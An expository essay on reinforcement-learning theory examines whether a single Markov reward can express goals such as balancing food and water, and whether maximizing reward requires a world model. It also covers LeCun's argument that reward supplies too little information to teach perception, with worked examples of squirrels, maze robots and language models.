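Suppose a squirrel can spend its day in one of three places. It values a unit of food at $w_F$ and a unit of water at $w_W$.

| | Food | Water | Weighted sum | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 10 | 0 | $10w_F$ | 0 |
| Stream | 0 | 10 | $10w_W$ | 0 |
| Riverbank | 4 | 4 | $4(w_F + w_W)$ | 4 |

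If the squirrel maximizes the weighted sum, it never chooses the riverbank as long as neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. The larger of $10w_F$ and $10w_W$ is at least their average, $5(w_F + w_W)$, which is more than the riverbank's $4(w_F + w_W)$. With equal weights of 1, for example, the three places score 10, 10 and 8. Two negative weights of similar size would give the riverbank the highest score, but only because the squirrel would then be avoiding food and water. A squirrel that maximizes the smaller of its two amounts goes to the riverbank and gets 4 of each.

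The riverbank loses because it is a poor compromise. If it offered 6 of each, an agent that weighted both equally would choose it. But a poor compromise may be the only option that keeps an animal alive.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this result for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. If a rule ranks policies by several rewards, one Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Maximizing the smaller of two rewards doesn't amount to a weighted sum unless the same reward is smaller under every policy.

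### Keeping totals in the state

The weighted sum pays the same for a nut whether or not the squirrel has had anything to drink. A designer can change this by adding the day's totals so far, $F_t$ and $W_t$, to the state and paying

$$r_t = \min(F_{t+1}, W_{t+1}) - \min(F_t, W_t)$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the smaller of the day's two totals, nuts eaten and water drunk. A squirrel that eats four nuts at the riverbank gets no reward until it drinks, then 1 for each of the first four units of water. If it eats ten nuts in the wood and drinks nothing, it gets 0. The reward is still a single number at each step, and an agent that maximizes the sum chooses the riverbank.

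Under this reward, a drink is worth 1 to a squirrel that has eaten more than it has drunk, and 0 otherwise. The changing exchange rate in the prefrontal cortex is therefore compatible with a single reward. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number and that the state can include weights that change with context.

A real squirrel's stomach and blood roughly reflect how much it has consumed, and Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the environment. They also let the environment's response depend on the whole history, so their definition allows rewards based on such totals.

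Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop the idea into a general method. They add a "stock" to the state, which is a running record of past rewards. The stock can have several components, so an agent can pursue goals such as keeping several bodily quantities near their targets. In the video game Pong, they trained a single agent that could finish with any of a range of scores, using the stock to set the target score. They also show how to turn some, but not all, objectives of this kind into ordinary reward maximization by redesigning the reward.

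No scalar reward can express the squirrel's goal if the smaller-amount rule is applied to average amounts, as Skalse and Abate apply it. Suppose the squirrel tosses a coin each morning to choose between the wood and the stream. It gets 5 food and 5 water on average, so under their rule the coin toss scores 5 and beats the riverbank. No scalar reward could rank the coin toss above both the wood and the stream, because its expected return is the average of theirs. Yet the squirrel goes without one or the other every day. The reward above gives the coin toss 0, which seems the better measure of what a squirrel needs.

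### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and six co-authors, including Singh and Precup from the 2021 paper, studied which tasks a Markov reward can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* give examples, such as reaching a goal in fewer than ten steps on average. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable policy. Abel and his co-authors prove that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

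One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Imagine a robot that walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Two policies are acceptable, red then blue (RB) and blue then red (BR). If the buttons don't affect where the robot goes, each policy's return is the sum of what it earns in the first room and what it earns in the second. Therefore

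$$J(RB) + J(BR) = J(RR) + J(BB)$$

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the task. Adding memory to the state again solves the problem. If the state records the last button pressed, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot presses the other colour.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and his co-authors drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

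The result depends on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate note that if a task is a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. They prefer to define a task as a ranking of policies because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

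Bowling and colleagues ask what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, and begin with four axioms from the decision theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
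- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a gamble between an apple and chocolate to a gamble between a banana and chocolate at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

A preference satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. The reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ can then be the resulting change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. The food-and-water reward has this form. In general, however, computing such a reward may require remembering the entire past.

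For a Markov reward, the preference must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that for any two futures $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. What happens now may shrink the difference between two futures, but it may not reverse their order. The squirrel's goal violates this axiom, since water is the better next find after a nut and food is the better next find after a drink. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given their reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

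In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) interpret these results by treating reward as a language for stating preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because very different numbers can express the same preference. Abel and Ho suspect that researchers have explored only a few of the possible assumptions linking rewards to preferences.

### Goals that memory does not help with

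If a goal violates one of the first four axioms, adding totals to the state will not make it expressible. A goal that limits an average is one example. Suppose an open field yields 10 food with a 2% risk of death, a hedge yields 4 food with no risk, and the squirrel must keep its average risk at or below 1%. The hedge is better than the field, because the field breaks the limit. But choosing between them by a coin toss yields an average of 7 food at 1% risk, which is better than either. This preference violates independence, and the expected return of a scalar reward can't reproduce it.

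Hamidi and Deacon argue that biological drives work this way, because variables such as body temperature have lethal limits. Their argument depends on the limits applying to averages, but a squirrel dies when its actual temperature gets too high, whatever its average, and a reward that stops at death can account for that. The argument is stronger for a designer who caps a robot's average accident rate. They also argue that completeness fails because evolution doesn't rank grass against grasshoppers, but this doesn't show that an individual grasshopper lacks a ranking of its own options.

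*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies goals that violate continuity, such as avoiding an outcome so bad that no benefit can compensate for even the smallest increase in its probability. Representing this goal requires two numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first. This supports Vamplew and his co-authors' claim that a single number can't represent some priorities. In practice the difference may be small, since for any finite list of behaviours with bounded rewards, a large enough penalty for the bad outcome produces the same ranking.

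### Birdsong and separate teaching signals

The young songbird in Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* needs opposite signals for singing and for deciding to practise. The brain area that controls singing could receive $q$, the quality of the song from 0 to 1, and the area that schedules practice could receive $1 - q$. Sending both areas the sum of these signals would be useless, because the sum is always 1.

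Byrnes considers rewarding the bird for its rate of improvement instead. A bad singer that improved slowly would then find practice unrewarding, although it ought to keep practising.

The bird's problem differs from the one in the riverbank example. A single number, such as how many offspring the bird has in its lifetime, could express why it should both sing well and practise. But that number would arrive too late and carry too little information to train either brain area, so one goal may need several teaching signals.

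Vamplew and his co-authors also make arguments about learning. An agent that receives only the sum of its food and water rewards can't tell how much came from each, so if water becomes more important, it has to learn again. An agent that tracks the two rewards separately can adjust almost immediately. They accept that an agent with one external reward might develop its own internal rewards, as evolution did, but think it more practical to design several rewards from the start.

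### What the 2021 claim needs

The demand claim requires only that there be some reward an agent can't collect in large amounts without perception, planning and the other abilities. Even if no Markov reward expresses the two-button task, the pebble collector still has the same reasons to learn about tides. To refute the claim along these lines, critics would have to find an ability that no scalar reward requires.

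Vamplew and his co-authors concede that knowledge, learning and imitation don't require more than one reward, but argue that sophisticated language does, because a speaker may want to persuade someone and also keep their trust. These two aims don't seem to require two rewards, since a salesperson who maximizes sales over a whole career has good reason to preserve customers' trust.

The results matter more for the explanatory reading, because Silver and colleagues extend it to all intelligence, including animal and human intelligence. If a person's goals violate independence, for example, they cannot be fully described as maximizing a scalar reward. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person may have consistent goals and pursue them inconsistently.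 That may be true, but it makes the explanatory reading harder to test in animals, whose behaviour is our main evidence of their goals.

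## Whether maximizing reward requires a world model

Silver and colleagues gave only examples to support the demand claim, that high reward in a rich environment requires abilities such as knowledge and planning. Other researchers have looked for a proof for one kind of knowledge, how the environment responds to an agent's actions. They usually define a world model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

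A proof that maximizing reward requires a world model would count against the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On his view, an agent can behave intelligently by responding to what it senses, without storing any representation of its surroundings.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. They proved a weaker claim than the one in their title. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem covers agents that minimize the entropy, or unpredictability, of their environment. Under several strong assumptions, such an agent must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes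 the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model of the system.

However, a constant policy also passes the test. Suppose the maze is one straight corridor, and the robot rolls forward whatever its camera shows. This policy is deterministic, and it gets the robot out as fast as possible. But nobody could work out from the policy how long the corridor is, or what would happen if the robot turned left.

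Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, attributes the flaw to short horizons, since a constant policy may be good enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires coordination over many steps. Short horizons are only part of the explanation, because rolling forward is the best policy in the corridor however many steps the run takes. It fails only when the robot has to reach the exit on some runs and go back to the start on others.

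### Reading probabilities off a policy

Richens and colleagues include this variety in their definition of an agent. Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, then chooses an action. The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A designer can chain these into a sequence, or join sequences with "or". A maintenance robot's goal, for example, might be either to complete a series of repair steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

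The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to some depth $n$. If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of $\delta$ must achieve it with probability at least $0.8(1-\delta)$. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained, and it doesn't require the agent's preferences to satisfy axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

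The assumptions about the environment are stricter. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and its policy is deterministic.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice and watching what it does first. Suppose there is an oily cell in the maze. When the robot rolls ahead from it, the robot skids into a side passage with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot the following goal:

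- press the red button, then roll ahead from the oily cell 25 times and skid at most $k$ times; or
- press the blue button, then roll ahead from the oily cell 25 times and skid more than $k$ times.

After the first step, the robot cannot influence the number of skids and can only keep returning to the oily cell and rolling ahead. The skill is in choosing the button, and a perfect agent presses the one whose condition is more likely to come true. With $k = 6$, the chance of at most 6 skids is 34%, so it presses blue. With $k = 7$, the chance of at most 7 is 51%, so it presses red. The observer asks about every $k$ from 0 to 25, sees the agent switch from blue to red at $k = 7$, and estimates the probability of a skid as 7/25, or 0.28.

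The observer needs only the first action for each goal, so never has to let the robot roll. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state yields a complete set of transition probabilities. Ordinary planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, and this procedure works backward from the policy and the goals to the model.

An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different place. With a failure rate of 0.2, the robot could still press blue at $k = 7$, because blue would succeed 49% of the time, almost as often as red at 51%. At $k = 8$ it would have to press red, which would succeed 68% of the time, compared with 32% for blue.

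### How accurate the model has to be

For an agent with failure rate $\delta$ on goals up to depth $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ obtained in this way satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true transition probability. The goal in the example has a depth of 51, with one subgoal for the button and two for each of the 25 attempts. The next table gives the bound for $P = 0.5$, where it is largest.

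| Goal depth | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

The last column is the most surprising, because an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must still encode the transition probabilities accurately if it keeps up that rate on very long goals. The bound for a perfect agent is looser than necessary. Such an agent switches at the median number of skids, which is always within 1 of the average, so 25 attempts determine the probability to within 0.04.

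The bound also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound on a perfect agent's error at depth 201 is about 0.003, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible and still satisfy the bound. A robot might therefore be very good at goals of this length while knowing nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that the bound disappears for an agent that is perfect at every goal about the next state but has no competence at longer ones. Its policy places no limits on any transition probability. To act perfectly, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the desired state, but not how likely that is. If all the actions in some state had the same effect, every choice there would be optimal, and the policy would be consistent with any transition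 probability from 0 to 1.

### Testing the method on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering.

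The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents gained experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced, after 10,000 steps. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 600, so increasing the depth beyond 50 helped little. Part of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

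Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents. The procedure worked anyway, which suggests that it doesn't depend on competence at every goal. But the agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned an explicit world model and used it to choose its actions. The procedure recovered that model from the actions alone. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find an existing model, but it can't show that an agent trained without one would acquire one.

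### Objections to the goals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in the proof are unnatural, since few people want a robot to skid at most seven times out of 25. They add that competence at these goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities, which would mean the theorem assumes something very close to its conclusion.

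The objection has some force because the proof uses the goals to infer probabilities, but ordinary decisions often have the same structure. Whether the maintenance robot should attempt the repair or look for an engineer depends on how likely each repair step is to work. A single decision reveals only which option is more likely to succeed. Many such decisions, with repairs of different lengths, would narrow down the probabilities.

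Later work also simplifies the goals. A goal that allows exactly 12 skids in 25 attempts is shorthand for 5,200,300 sequences joined by "or". *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that two sequences at a time are enough. In the maze, the robot could choose between skidding once and crossing the oil several times in a row without skidding. When the chance of a skid is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three clean crossings ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$) to one skid, but prefers one skid to four clean crossings ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$). An observer can tell from these two choices alone that the probability of a skid lies between 0.28 and 0.32.

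### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents that see everything. Cifuentes proves a similar result for random policies, with a weaker guarantee. At depth 201, with $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.4, the bound on the error rises from about 0.06 for a deterministic agent to about 0.12. The failure rate also has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

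Nayebi also relaxes the assumption about competence. In his version, the agent's failure rate only has to be low on average over a set of test goals, and its policy may be random. This is much closer to what one could measure in a real agent. In the original bound, longer goals eventually reduce the error to zero for any failure rate below 1, but in Nayebi's, part of the error depends on the average failure rate and doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. This part remains because an agent with a low average failure rate may still have learned nothing about one part of its environment.

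Cifuentes extends his theorem to agents that receive only partial observations, including an agent for which every state looks the same. Such an agent can't find the oily cell on purpose. But the goals have no deadline, so it can wander at random until it has rolled ahead from the cell 25 times, and the theorem still requires it to press the right button at the start. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and notes that the agent can achieve a goal without realizing it. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. He concedes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. He also suspects that a penalty for taking longer could make the theorem false.

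Nayebi starts from this second situation, where the tests concern future observations. Two different hidden worlds can produce the same observations in every test of a given length, so we can't tell from an agent's good performance which of them it is in. He proves instead that the agent's memory must distinguish between situations in which the tests would turn out differently. Suppose two doors in the maze look identical, but a robot will probably see a window after going through the first and probably won't after going through the second. A robot that bets correctly at both doors has to remember something about how it got there. It doesn't have to distinguish between situations that would give the same results in every test.

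This version of the demand claim is more realistic than the original theorem, since animals and robots never see the full state of the world. It is also weaker, because an agent needs to know only what its tasks test and may have a wrong or incomplete picture of everything else.

### What a single reward requires

All of these theorems concern agents with many goals, whereas the 2021 paper starts from one reward. Harwood and colleagues calculate that a policy optimal for just one reward reveals exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about its environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ is the number of actions. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

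The proof counts policies. With two rooms and two buttons, there are four deterministic policies, because the agent can press either button in each room. Suppose an observer initially considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Swapping what the two buttons do in either room gives an equally likely environment, and the best policy swaps its choice of button in that room. So each of the four policies is the best in a quarter of all environments. Learning which policy is the best rules out the other three quarters, a gain of two bits. With $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $m^n$ policies, and the same argument gives $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits.

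In an environment like the experiment's, with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment has $20 \times 5 \times 19 = 1{,}900$ free parameters, because the 20 probabilities for each state-action pair must add up to 1. Recording only whether each parameter is high or low could take up to 1,900 bits. An agent that is optimal for one reward therefore carries some information about its world, but only a tiny fraction of what a complete model would contain.

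The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximizes discounted, finite-horizon or average reward. It assumes that the agent sees the full state, has no memory, never chooses at random and is exactly optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal agents, the kind that exist in practice, to future work.

The figure of 46 bits also depends on the observer's starting beliefs, which don't have to be uniform but must treat the actions as interchangeable. In a real maze, most people would expect rolling forward to be useful more often than spinning on the spot. An observer who expected this would learn less from finding out that the best policy was to roll forward, so 46 bits is a maximum.

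Writing down the policy, as 20 choices among 5 actions, takes the same 46 bits. The proof applies equally to every policy, so a constant policy also carries 46 bits if it is optimal. The robot that always rolls forward therefore counts as having as much information about its world as any other optimal agent. The information comes from the observer's knowledge that the policy is the best one for a particular reward. Someone who found the same policy in a robot without knowing how well it worked would learn nothing about the maze.

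This also explains why the $n \log_2 m$ result is consistent with the theorem about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The result applies even to such an agent, if it might start in any state. The agent's policy gives information about the environment by showing which action is better in each state, but it doesn't reveal the size of any particular probability.

### Models that predict only what matters for value

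An agent with one reward can ignore a great deal. Christopher Grimm, André Barreto, Satinder Singh and David Silver made this precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Singh and Silver went on to co-write the 2021 paper. A model with rewards $\hat r$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$ is value equivalent to the real environment if

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P_{ss'}(a)\, v(s')\Big]$$

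has the same value as it would with the true rewards and probabilities. This must hold in every state $s$, for every policy $\pi$ in a chosen set and every function $v$ in another chosen set. The expression is the one-step look-ahead from the section on bootstrapping.

Suppose a left turn in the maze leads to room E with probability 0.3 and to room F with probability 0.7. If both rooms are equally far from the exit and have a value of 0.5, a model in which the robot always ends up in E still gives the correct look-ahead value for turning left. The model is therefore good enough for choosing whether to turn left, even though it is badly wrong about where the turn leads.

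If the robot also sometimes needs a charger in room E, then for that purpose E has a value of 1 and F has a value of 0, and the model has to get the 0.3 right. Grimm and his co-authors show in general that the set of acceptable models shrinks as one adds policies and functions. With enough of both, only the true environment remains. Their result and the theorem about many goals both indicate that an agent needs to know more about its environment when it has more to do.

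The claim should therefore be only that maximizing a single reward requires an agent to know what affects that reward. This knowledge doesn't necessarily include an accurate picture of the environment, but it comes closer to one when more of the environment affects the reward.

### From one reward to many goals

Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward in a rich environment gives an agent many subgoals. If these subgoals were varied and long enough, the theorems about agents with many goals would also apply to an agent with one reward.

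An environment where this works is easy to construct. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 each time it completes its owner's latest instruction. The instruction is part of the state, so this is a single reward in a single environment. If the instructions include enough either-or goals, the robot can earn close to the maximum only if it succeeds at most of them. That is roughly the condition in Nayebi's theorem. This theorem fits the case better than the original theorem does, because a robot that maximizes its total reward may neglect instructions that rarely come up.

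But in this example the owner supplies the variety. For a squirrel, it would have to come from the seasons, the trees, the other animals and the squirrel's own body, and some of it does. In the food-and-water example, a change in the squirrel's body has much the same effect as a new goal, so the squirrel has to know where to find both food and water.

But many decisions don't require precise estimates. Suppose that thieves take 30% of the nuts hidden under oaks and 50% of those hidden in open ground. A squirrel that believed the figures were 10% and 90% would still hide its nuts under the oaks and lose nothing. It would need better estimates only if it sometimes faced a closer decision, such as whether to walk further to a safer tree. The accuracy of the model needed to maximize a single reward therefore depends on how many different decisions the environment presents and how close the options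 are in value. Nobody has measured this for a natural environment.

Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation tasks could explain why animals evolved a wide range of mental abilities. An animal that had to get either-or decisions right the first time, perhaps because a mistake could kill it, would need a world model. The same model could support abilities such as imagination and reasoning about causes. This explanation is possible, but it assumes that animals had to be good at a wide range of long tasks, which the 2021 paper needs to establish.

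A model that is good enough for many goals may still lack causal knowledge. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that, as Richens and Everitt showed in 2024, an agent would need this knowledge to cope with changes in the environment itself. So what an agent must learn depends on the kind of richness in its environment as well as the amount. The robot needs to know less in a kitchen where only its tasks change than in one where the appliances also start to work differently.

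### Containing a model and planning with it

The theorems assume an agent that is already competent, so they don't apply to a maze robot that never reaches the exit. They also don't show that training on reward will produce a competent agent. The results therefore support the demand claim but neither support nor refute the learning conjecture.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem rules out a general agent that lacks the information in a world model. Model-free training could still produce a general agent, as long as the agent's network came to encode such a model. But if a world is too complicated for anyone to learn a good model of it, no training method can produce an agent that reliably achieves goals that take many steps in it.

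The theorem also doesn't show that a competent agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it. In an extreme case, the agent could be a lookup table. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts for each, the observer needs the answers to 50,000 red-or-blue choices. A table could store these answers, along with 400 entries giving the next action on the way from any state to any other. After pressing a button, the agent would follow the stored route to the right cell, take the required action and repeat.

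The observer could extract an accurate world model from this table, so the table contains one. But the agent doesn't plan with that model. It looks up one entry and acts, without predicting anything.

The table works only because it covers a small set of goals. The full theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a given depth, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No physical memory could hold a separate answer for each one. A real agent with that much competence would need a more compact way to work out its answers, and planning with a stored model is an obvious candidate. This argument relies on limited memory and does not follow from the theorem itself, and it is weaker for agents that need only a modest range of skills.

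Two agents can have the same policy even though only one of them plans. An observer who studies only their choices, like the one in the proof, can't tell them apart. Researchers have to examine the computation inside a trained network to find out whether it plans.

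## Whether reward carries too little information to teach perception and world knowledge

An agent that succeeds at many long tasks must know a lot about its environment, but the theorems don't explain how it could acquire that knowledge. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, has argued since 2016 that very little of this knowledge can come from reward.

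### The cherry on the cake

LeCun introduced the argument at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, by comparing intelligence to a cake. In the version Synced (2019) quotes, "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. In 2019 LeCun changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised".

LeCun (2017) also estimated how much information each kind of training provides. LeCun (2019) and LeCun (2022) repeated the estimates.

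| Training | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A single reward, given once in a while | A few bits for some samples |
| Supervised learning | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Self-supervised learning | Any part of its input from any other part | Millions of bits |

In its strongest form, the objection is that reward provides too few bits of information. A network that can see has millions of weights or more, which start out random, so everything it knows must come from training. If the only feedback is whether a run succeeded, 100 runs can produce at most $2^{100}$ different sequences of results. With everything else held fixed, they can lead to at most $2^{100}$ different networks, which amounts to 100 bits of learning. If it takes a million bits to specify good perception and a good model of the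 world, the agent needs at least a million runs.

Vision supplies far more data than reward does. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes through the optic nerves, slightly more than the text that trains a typical large language model. LeCun uses the figure to argue for training on real-world data, but it can also be compared with reward. One bit of reward for every waking second would total only 7 megabytes in four years.

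LeCun has become more critical of reinforcement learning. In his 2017 slides, he wrote "Not a jab at RL" and mentioned that his own laboratory used it. In the 2026 lecture, he advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, in which an agent uses a world model to search for the actions with the best predicted outcome. He would keep reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result.

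### Rare, uninformative and hard to attribute

The cake comparison merges three complaints, each of which can be true without the others. Reward is rare, it carries little information when it comes, and it doesn't show which action or percept earned it.

To see the effect of rarity alone, suppose the maze is a row of 20 rooms with two doors each. One door leads to the next room (or, in the last room, to the exit), and the other leads back to the first room. A run ends after 20 doors, so the robot gets out only if it chooses correctly every time. A robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$ and needs 1,048,576 runs on average to earn its first reward. A plain policy gradient learns nothing from the runs before that.

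After the first reward, progress is much faster. In the next table, each room has its own weight, which works like the weight at junction A. The step size is 1, and there is no discounting.

| Successful runs so far | Probability of the right door in each room | Average runs until the next success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 13,100 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 220 |
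| 4 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 39 |

The robot spends about 99% of these runs waiting for the first success.

A reward can also be frequent and still carry little information. Suppose the robot looks at a picture of one of 64 rooms, guesses which room it is, and immediately receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. There is no doubt about which action earned the reward, but a random guess is usually wrong, and learning that the room isn't number 17 leaves 63 possibilities. On average, the result of a guess carries 0.12 bits. A supervised learner would receive the correct room number each time, which carries 6 bits.

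LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss the problem of attribution in chess and Go, where a player has to finish a game to find out whether the moves were good. LeCun describes reinforcement learning as a way of working backward from the result to assign credit to individual moves.

Suppose the robot passes 20 junctions on every run, but only its turn at one of them determines whether it reaches the exit. Half of its random runs succeed, so the reward is common and each result carries a full bit of information. However, the policy gradient changes the weights for all 20 junctions by the same amount. With a baseline of 0.5, every run moves the important junction's weight in the right direction and each of the other 19 weights in a random direction. The random movements partly cancel out, so after 100 runs with small steps, the important weight has moved about ten times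 as far as a typical unimportant one.

A more careful learner could do this much faster. There are 40 possible explanations of the results, because the robot has to turn either left or right at one of 20 junctions. Each run rules out about half of the remaining wrong explanations, so seven or eight runs would usually be enough. In this case learning is slow because the policy gradient extracts only part of the information in the rewards.

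### The information in a result

If a run succeeds with probability $p$, its result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. When success has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the average is about 0.011 bits, so an agent that needed a million bits would have to complete at least 88 million runs. The figure is the same for an agent that succeeds 999 times in 1,000, because its results are equally predictable.

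A robot that picks doors at random in the row of rooms gets about 0.00002 bits of information from the result of each run. Over 1,048,576 runs this adds up to 21 bits, close to the 20 bits needed to write down the right door in every room. The robot has very little to learn, and the task is slow only because the reward supplies so little information per run.

### The information in an image

LeCun's figure for self-supervised learning has a different weakness. It counts everything the network has to predict, whether or not it is worth knowing. Programs that learn Atari games often reduce each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels, which is 56,448 raw bits at 8 bits per pixel. In Pong, however, the position of the ball and the heights of the two paddles are only four numbers, which would need about 26 bits even if each could take 84 values. An agent that has seen the previous few frames can predict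 most of those bits.

Much of what remains may be noise. If a camera randomly changed the lowest bit of each pixel, every frame would contain 7,056 bits that no network could predict and no robot could use.

In his 2017 slides, LeCun called the bits from unsupervised learning "unreliable", and he has since built his research around the problem. In the conversation with Manyika, he argues that nobody can predict a video pixel by pixel, because too many details aren't determined by what came before. He wants systems to predict an abstract representation that leaves those details out, like the embeddings described earlier. His preferred method therefore deliberately discards most of the millions of bits he counted in the slides.

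A learner may also receive information that it cannot use. An encrypted map of the maze, for example, contains the whole route but is useless to a robot without the key. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from a checker's verdicts, builds on this distinction between receiving information and being able to use it, and traces the distinction to earlier work on usable information.

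Even so, prediction probably has a large advantage over reward. If only one bit in each image were useful, a run of 1,000 images would supply 1,000 useful bits, while the run's pass-or-fail result would supply at most one.

### Counts for language models

Researchers have recently applied the argument to large language models. These models first learn to predict text (pre-training), and many are then trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Toby Ord compared the two stages in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), using the token, a word or part of a word, as his unit.

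| Stage | Assumption | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pre-training | Any token in the vocabulary could come next | At most 16 bits |
| Most of pre-training | The context makes the next token fairly predictable | About 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | One pass-or-fail result per 10,000 tokens | Less than 0.0001 bits |
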